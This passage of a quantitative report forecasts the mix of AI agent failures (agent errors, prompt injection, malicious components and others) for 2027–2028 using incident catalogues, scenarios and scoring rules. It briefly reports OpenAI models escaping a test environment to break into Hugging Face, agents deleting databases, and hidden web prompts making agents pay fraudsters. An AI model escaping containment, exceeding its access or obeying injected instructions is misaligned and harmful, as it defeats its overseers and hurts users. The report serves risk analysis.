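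Correlated failure also makes the historical record misleading. Two years of data would almost certainly include some independent failures but would have a 98% chance of including no shared failure. A forecaster using those data would then estimate the average loss from shared failures at zero, even though the true average equals the average loss from independent failures.

Every failure class except perhaps the simplest agent errors has some way of reaching many victims:

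| Failure class | What the victims share | What limits the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious component | A package, skill or tool server | Only those who install or update it are exposed |
| Known flaw or zero-day | The code of an agent platform | Attackers must reach each server before its owner fixes it |
| Misconfiguration | An unsafe default setting | Some owners change the default |
| Credential abuse | A supplier with access to many customers | Each key opens only some accounts |
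| Prompt injection | A model that follows the same text | The text must reach each agent, and the provider can block it |
| Agent error | A model or tool that handles a hazard badly | The hazard must also be present where the agent works |

Malicious components probably spread most easily. An attacker uploads one file, and automatic updates can install it on thousands of machines within minutes, as happened with LiteLLM. Attacks on flaws in a popular platform spread almost as easily, because an attacker can scan for vulnerable servers and run the same exploit against all of them.

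Supply-chain failures make up only 2% of the claims in Verizon's data, but their median loss is $252,666, three times the overall median. The largest 2.5% of claims, about 15, each exceed $100 million, for a total of at least $1.5 billion. The real losses were higher because these claims had reached their policy limits.

### Whether an agent error can spread

The supply-chain claims include both malware and outages caused by ordinary bugs, so a fault can reach many companies without an attacker. The 2024 CrowdStrike update wasn't malicious either. The published totals for these claims don't separate bugs from malware, so we can't tell which cost more.

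Most agent errors don't spread in this way. If an agent deletes a company's database because the tests use that same database, the mistake doesn't spread to other companies. Other agents may be just as likely to make it, but they will encounter the hazard on different days, if at all, so the losses resemble the independent case.

A change to a shared model or tool could expose many users to the same hazard at once. Suppose a million people use a file assistant, and an update makes it treat empty cloud placeholders as complete files. Before the maker withdraws the update, 1% of them ask the assistant to reorganise a synced folder. If it deletes the only copies in a quarter of those cases, 2,500 people lose files. The maker will probably hear about the problem quickly, but not in time to prevent those losses.

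Using models from several companies would help only partly. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, all five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 cases, so some hazards can cause failures in models from four companies. In another 39 cases, only some of the models caused harm, so a mix of models could keep one fault from affecting every agent.

An agent can also harm companies that run no agents themselves by breaking a service that many companies depend on. Kiro reportedly harmed a cloud platform's customers by breaking part of the platform. Such harm would fit the pattern in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), which examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The most costly incidents usually spread through trusted access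 or shared data, and rarely because a partner was malicious.

Agents can also spread problems to one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. That required many agents that could communicate, and an assistant working alone on someone's laptop has no other agents to communicate with.

A forecaster can allow for shared errors by adding their expected loss to that of ordinary errors. If ordinary agent errors cost $50 million a year and a shared error would cost 100,000 users $2,000 each, the shared error would cost $200 million in total. A 25% chance of it happening in a year would add $50 million to the expected loss, doubling it, while a 1% chance would add only $2 million. The catalogues don't yet include an agent error on that scale, and a record of about two years is too short to distinguish well between those two probabilities.

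## A worked forecast of the mix for 2027 and 2028

Nobody has the data to forecast the mix of agent failures precisely, but companies still have to set budgets for 2027. The calculation below starts from recorded incidents, corrects for those that stay hidden, projects the result forward and multiplies it by an average loss. Inputs marked "assumed" are judgements without a source, and readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

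### From two counts to a range of shares

In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild had no attacker. In the Agent Incident Registry, the comparable count is 34 of 81. A beta distribution shows how much uncertainty comes from having so few incidents. It gives each possible share s between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1)

and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). The forecaster first chooses a prior, which describes what seemed likely before anyone counted. Beta(1, 1), the prior assumed here, treats every share as equally likely. Each incident without an attacker then adds 1 to a, and each attack adds 1 to b.

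| Catalogue | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval | Chance that most harmful incidents have no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | Beta(63, 11) | 85% | 76–92% | Practically 100% |
| Agent Incident Registry | Beta(35, 48) | 42% | 32–53% | 8% |

This prior adds the equivalent of two imaginary incidents, one of each kind, so it has little effect beside 72 real ones. A forecaster who was already confident that the share was near half might use Beta(10, 10), which would lower the ROGUE-AI mean to 78%.

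The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the catalogues include. Pooling the counts would give 96 of 153, or 63%, with a narrow interval, but that figure wouldn't describe either catalogue.

Both intervals are also too narrow, because they treat incidents as independent. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of their main records involved realized harm, with an ordinary 95% interval of 20–29%. The interval widened to 15–38% when they resampled whole websites instead of single records to account for this dependence. An interval 2.5 times as wide corresponds to about a sixth as many independent records. If the same applied here, the registry's 81 incidents would carry as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the interval for incidents without an attacker would run from 20% to 68%.

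### Extending the estimate to seven classes

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to several classes. It has one number αₖ for each class, and the mean share of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the αs. Each class's share, taken alone, follows a beta distribution.

Of ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker, 2 were prompt injections and 8 were other attacks. Adding one imaginary incident to each category as a prior gives a Dirichlet(63, 3, 9) distribution, with mean shares of 84%, 4% and 12%. The 95% interval for prompt injection is about 1–9%. The prior affects this category more because it has so few incidents, raising the estimate from 2.8% to 4%.

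These figures can't serve as the starting mix, because ROGUE-AI omits most break-ins through open servers, stolen keys and software flaws. The assumed mix for 2026, per 100 recorded incidents, is therefore 65 agent errors, 10 malicious components, 9 misconfigurations, 7 cases of credential abuse, 5 known flaws, 3 prompt injections and 1 zero-day. The agent-error share is about halfway between the shares in the two catalogues. The split of the other 35 is a guess informed by the breach reports.

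The αs are assumed to add up to 20, as if the mix came from only 20 independent incidents. The interval for agent error is then 44–84%, which covers nearly the whole gap between the catalogues. The interval for prompt injection runs from almost zero to 13%.

### Correcting for incidents that stay hidden

If an incident of class k becomes public with probability dₖ, the estimated true count is the recorded count divided by dₖ. Suppose 31% of agent errors become public but only 5% of attacks do. ROGUE-AI's 62 errors would then represent 200 real errors, and its 10 attacks would represent 200 real attacks. For attacks to be as common as errors, errors would have to be 6.2 times as likely to become public. In the registry, attacks already outnumber errors, so if attacks are less likely to become public, their true lead is larger than the recorded one.

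Overlap between databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents each one misses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. One had 20, the other had 16, and only 6 appeared in both. If the databases found incidents independently, the total number of such incidents would be about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), but together the databases hold only 30. The true total is probably higher than 53, because both databases rely on press coverage and tend to miss the same cases.

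This method can't count incidents that nobody reported. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their registry, whose duplicate reports don't show how many events stayed secret. The size of the correction for unreported theft is therefore a judgement. The forecast assumes that prompt injections become public a quarter as often as agent errors, and other attacks half as often. The absolute reporting rates don't affect the shares. Adjusting the 100 recorded incidents by these ratios gives 65 errors, 12 prompt injections and 64 other attacks, which lowers agent error's share from 65% to 46%.

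### Why recent growth is a poor guide

ROGUE-AI's eligible pool contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Over the same periods, attacks rose only from 50 to 59. If incidents continued at the same monthly rate, 2026 would end with about 92 incidents without an attacker and 71 attacks. If each category then grew by the same factor in 2027 and 2028 as it did from 2025 to 2026, there would be about 4,700 incidents without an attacker and 142 attacks in 2028, and agent error would account for 97% of incidents.

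That extrapolation would be a mistake, because only 72 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues kept caused harm in the wild. Of the 109 attacks, 88 are demonstrations, so the growth in attacks mostly reflects how much researchers published. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker come from AI companies' evaluations. If all 27 appeared in 2026, the yearly growth in the rest would still be large, but closer to fivefold than sevenfold. Part of that growth must come from companies running more agents, which raises every class of failure without changing the mix.

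A catalogue of failures can grow much faster than the number of new failures, as the CVE catalogue of software flaws did in early 2026. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that CVE publications in the first four months of 2026 ran 46% above the forecast he tested. GitHub alone published 3,528 more than in the same months of 2025, partly by giving CVE numbers to advisories that already existed.

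The forecast therefore assumes that agent error will grow much more slowly. In all three scenarios, errors per agent rise by 20% a year before accounting for any new controls, which assumes that agents' workloads grow somewhat faster than their judgement improves.

### Three scenarios

If attacks on agents stay unprofitable for most criminals, each agent suffers as many attacks in 2028 as in 2026 (assumed).

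If prompt injections become profitable, we assume that the number per agent triples each year, malicious components double, and the other attacks grow by half. There is already some evidence for this scenario. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two active campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, that used hidden instructions on websites to make agents pay. The AI-generated summary mentions financial losses but gives no amounts. Two campaigns don't establish that the method is profitable, but they are stronger evidence than a researcher's demonstration.

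For the case where companies tighten permissions, I assume that a quarter of agents work under the mature company's controls in 2027 and half in 2028, and that the controls work as well as they did in the earlier comparison with early adopters. Attacks otherwise stay at their 2026 level.

These are the estimated shares of incidents:

| Failure class | 2026 | 2028, attacks stay unprofitable | 2028, attacks become profitable | 2028, permissions tightened |
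|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 46% | 55% | 25% | 55% |
| Malicious component | 14% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| Credential abuse | 10% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Prompt injection | 9% | 7% | 28% | 8% |
| Known flaw | 7% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Zero-day | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| *Range for agent error* | | 23–84% | 7–57% | 23–83% |
| *Incidents per agent (2026 = 100)* | 100 | 120 | 270 | 79 |

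For 2027, agent error's share is 51% if attacks stay unprofitable, 35% if they become profitable and 50% if companies tighten permissions.

Tightening permissions leaves agent error's share at 55%, but each agent has about a third fewer incidents than it would without the change. A company that looked only at the mix would wrongly conclude that the controls had no effect.

The controls may also work less well against attackers than against accidents, because attackers can adapt. When Wang and colleagues rewrote attacks to get around checks on tools, the attacks caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions, up from 26 of 730 under the same kind of check before the rewriting. If tighter permissions reduced errors as assumed but attackers found a way around every control, agent error's share would be 44%.

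To get losses, the forecast assumes that the average attack costs five times as much as the average agent error, whatever the kind of attack. Five is a compromise. An outage costs the victim about the same whether or not there was an attacker, but among large losses in ordinary computing, ransomware costs about 17 times as much as accidental leaks. The shares of loss in 2028 are then:

| Failure class | Attacks stay unprofitable | Attacks become profitable | Permissions tightened | Expected loss, all scenarios |
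|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 20% | 6% | 19% | 13% |
| Malicious component | 21% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| Misconfiguration | 19% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 15% | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Prompt injection | 13% | 35% | 14% | 24% |
| Known flaw | 11% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Zero-day | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| *Range for agent error* | 4–62% | 1–30% | 4–61% | |

Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The last column uses assumed probabilities of 50% for attacks staying unprofitable, 20% for attacks becoming profitable and 30% for tighter permissions. It averages dollars rather than percentages, so scenarios with more harm count for more. The scenario with profitable attacks contributes nearly half of the expected loss despite its 20% probability, because agents suffer many more incidents in it.

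Prompt injection's 24% therefore depends heavily on an unlikely scenario. If injections doubled each year in that scenario instead of tripling, prompt injection's share of expected loss would fall to 16%. Misconfiguration, credential abuse, known flaws and zero-days, all familiar from ordinary computing, together account for about 40%. The ranking of individual attack classes means little because the forecast gives them all the same average cost.

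### Which assumption matters most

The ranges for agent error come from the ratio of errors to attacks. Each uncertain assumption can multiply or divide that ratio by some factor. The assumed factors are about 2.6 for the starting mix, 2.2 for reporting and 2 for growth. If the assumptions are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√((ln 2.6)² + (ln 2.2)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.42

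This corresponds to a combined factor of e^1.42, or about 4.1. If attacks stay unprofitable, the forecast for 2028 is 1.23 errors per attack. Dividing and multiplying by 4.1 gives a range of 0.30 to 5.1 errors per attack, so errors make up between 23% and 84% of errors and attacks combined. For losses, the relative cost of attacks adds another factor of 3.4, which raises the combined factor to about 6.5.

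Changing one assumption at a time shows where better data would help most. The results are for 2028 if attacks stay unprofitable:

| Assumption | Values tried | Agent error's share of incidents | Agent error's share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error's share of recorded incidents in 2026 | 44% to 84% | 34% to 78% | 9% to 41% |
| How many times less often attacks become public | 1 to 5 | 73% to 35% | 35% to 10% |
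| Yearly change in errors per agent | −20% to +60% | 35% to 69% | 10% to 30% |
| Cost of an average attack, in average errors | 1.5 to 17 | No effect | 45% to 7% |

The forecast share of incidents depends most on the starting mix, and the share of loss depends most on the cost of attacks. Recoding both catalogues under the seven classes could make the starting mix less uncertain without collecting more incidents. A better estimate of the cost of attacks requires insurers' data.

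Agent error causes most of the incidents in two of the three scenarios but less than half of the loss in all of them. The result for loss is less fragile than it looks from the 20% figure. Even if attacks stay unprofitable, they cause most of the loss as long as the average attack costs more than 1.23 times as much as the average error. With uncorrected ROGUE-AI counts, that threshold would be 6.2. One very large error that hit many customers at once could still reverse the result for a single year.

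### Published forecasts of agent incidents

The research firm Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control or prompt injection. The worked forecast is consistent with this if weak access control means misconfiguration and credential abuse. Those two classes and prompt injection together make up 58% of attacks in 2028 if attacks stay unprofitable or permissions tighten, and 63% if attacks become profitable. Because the share is above half in every scenario, Gartner's prediction gives a company little help in choosing between defences.

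In April 2026, Gartner forecast that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expects 15% to have a major one by 2029, up from 3%. The share of affected applications would grow by about 41% a year for minor incidents and 50% for major ones. These forecasts have a denominator, the number of applications, which the incident catalogues lack. But Gartner didn't define "minor" or "major" in its announcement or explain how it arrived at the figures. Gartner also expects AI applications to drive half of all incident-response work by 2028, but staff can spend a long time on an incident that does little harm.

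Gartner changed what another of its predictions covers but kept the number the same. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024) reports Gartner's forecast that abuse of AI agents, by outsiders or malicious insiders, would be behind 25% of company breaches by 2028. In June 2026, Gartner again predicted 25% by 2028, but for breaches that come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and controls. The Spanish breach, in which a criminal's own agent broke into a billing system, could count under the older wording but probably not the newer one.

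Prediction markets have more carefully written rules, but few people trade on these questions. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* stood at 21% in April. It resolves yes if a company worth more than $10 billion suffers over $1 billion in damage, goes bankrupt or loses half its market value because of an agent that its own staff started without meaning harm. Damage from buggy code that a person approved doesn't count. The 21% looks high given that the largest documented agent error with a dollar figure is the $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer.

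A broader market, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, covers any AI incident with $1 billion in losses, counting each death as $10 million. In October 2025, its prices implied a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2028. Assuming none has happened before the year starts, that means a 27% chance during 2027 and 16% during 2028. It's hard to see why the danger would fall as AI use grows, so the later prices probably reflect thin trading.

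Vague wording can also make a forecast impossible to score. In May 2025, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025* gave 70% to "any incident involving prompt injection in production". EchoLeak became public a month later with no known victim, so whether it qualifies depends on what "incident" means.

### How past cyber forecasts turned out

In July 2025, the 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated* (2025) gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance of it happening before the end of January 2027. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). This appears to be the kind of event the question describes, and it came two years before the median date.

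One early event doesn't prove the forecasters badly wrong, since a quarter of events should fall before a forecaster's 25% date. But they may have given too little weight to tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had suggested that leading models without safeguards could carry out such an attack, though they hadn't indicated how it would happen.

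Forecasts of the number of published software flaws have a longer record. FIRST, the forum that oversees EPSS, underestimated the 2024 total by more than 6,000, according to DIGIT. For 2025 it predicted between 41,000 and 50,000, and Computer Weekly reports a final count of 49,972, just inside the range.

FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST later raised its estimate to about 66,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count had reached 100,222 by 13 November. At the average pace so far, the year would end at about 115,000. Monthly totals have been rising, so the final count could exceed the upper limit of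 FIRST's interval. FIRST's medians for 2027 and 2028, 51,018 and 53,289 according to SecurityBrief UK, are only about half of the 2026 count so far.

FIRST's model was trained on data from years when people found most flaws. Cornelißen cites a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the 2026 surge to searches with AI, an effect that could hardly have shown up in the earlier data. There is even less past data for forecasting agent failures. The wide February interval was more useful than either point estimate, which is a good reason to give the ranges for agent error more weight than the midpoints.

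The number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number published. KBY Technologies counted 45% more additions to CISA's KEV catalogue by late November than a year earlier, while CVE publications more than doubled. Forecasters who want to predict harm should therefore choose questions about exploitation or loss.

### Four questions and how to score them

A forecast of shares is hard to check because nobody will count every incident. These four questions test parts of it using sources that should exist when the answers are due. The probabilities are assumed, and the reasoning for each follows.

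1. *Will more than half of the harmful incidents in the 2027 records of the Agent Incident Registry have no attacker?* Count only records with realized harm in which a generative AI system acted, using the September 2026 coding rules. Resolve from the registry as it stands on 31 March 2028, and cancel the question if fewer than 30 records qualify. **Forecast: 55%.** The past share was 42%, but incidents without an attacker seem to be growing faster.
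2. *Will CISA add at least five flaws in agent software to its KEV catalogue during 2027?* Count products whose documentation describes them as tools for building, running or connecting AI agents. Resolve from the catalogue on 15 January 2028. **Forecast: 60%.**
3. *Will prompt injection cause a documented loss of at least $1 million in 2027?* A court, regulator, police force or victim must confirm the amount and the method by 30 June 2028. An estimate from a security company doesn't count. **Forecast: 30%.**
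4. *Will an agent that nobody attacked cause a loss of at least $100 million between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028?* The agent itself must take the harmful step, and a company filing, court, regulator or insurer must give the amount by 30 June 2029. **Forecast: 15%.**

The second forecast starts from the 28 exploited flaws in AI products that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, a rate of 56 a year. CISA had listed about a fifth of the new flaws that attackers exploited on VulnCheck's decoys, which suggests 11 KEV entries a year. Assuming half of those are in agent software, the expected number is 5.5 a year. If listings are independent, the chance of at least five in a year is 64%. This is rounded down here because CISA might define its priorities differently.

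For the fourth, suppose 20 agent errors a year cost more than the $441,000 transfer, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a equal to 1. One in 227 errors would reach $100 million, so the chance of at least one that large among the 40 errors over two years is about 16%. The same arithmetic gives about a 1% chance of a $1 billion error in one year, far below the 21% on Manifold. The true gap is probably smaller, because this calculation leaves out shared failures that hit many customers at once, and Manifold's rules also let a collapse in market value count.

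The third question is the most useful for telling the scenarios apart. Suppose a documented theft of $1 million has a 75% chance if attacks become profitable and a 19% chance otherwise. A "yes" would raise the probability of profitable attacks from 20% to 50%, and a "no" would lower it to 7%.

Detailed rules about what counts prevent arguments later. In one question about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the RAND Forecasting Initiative excluded blocked attempts, data breaches that didn't disrupt anything, and most disruptions shorter than two hours. The crowd's final forecast was a 4% chance of a qualifying attack, and none happened.

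Forecasters can score such questions with the Brier score, which is also used to evaluate EPSS. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The RAND crowd scored 0.0016. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance of such a report before 2025. The answer was no, so they scored 0.0025. If it had been yes, they would have scored 0.9025.

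A good score on one unlikely event shows little skill, because almost anyone would have done well. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 5% probability to each of 20 separate events, and exactly one happens. The average score is 0.0475. Someone who said 0% each time would average 0.05, which is only slightly worse, even though they called the event that happened impossible.

Four questions are too few to judge the worked forecast. Even if all four probabilities are exactly right, the expected average score is 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. A forecaster would need dozens of similar questions, ideally with new ones each quarter, to test the method.
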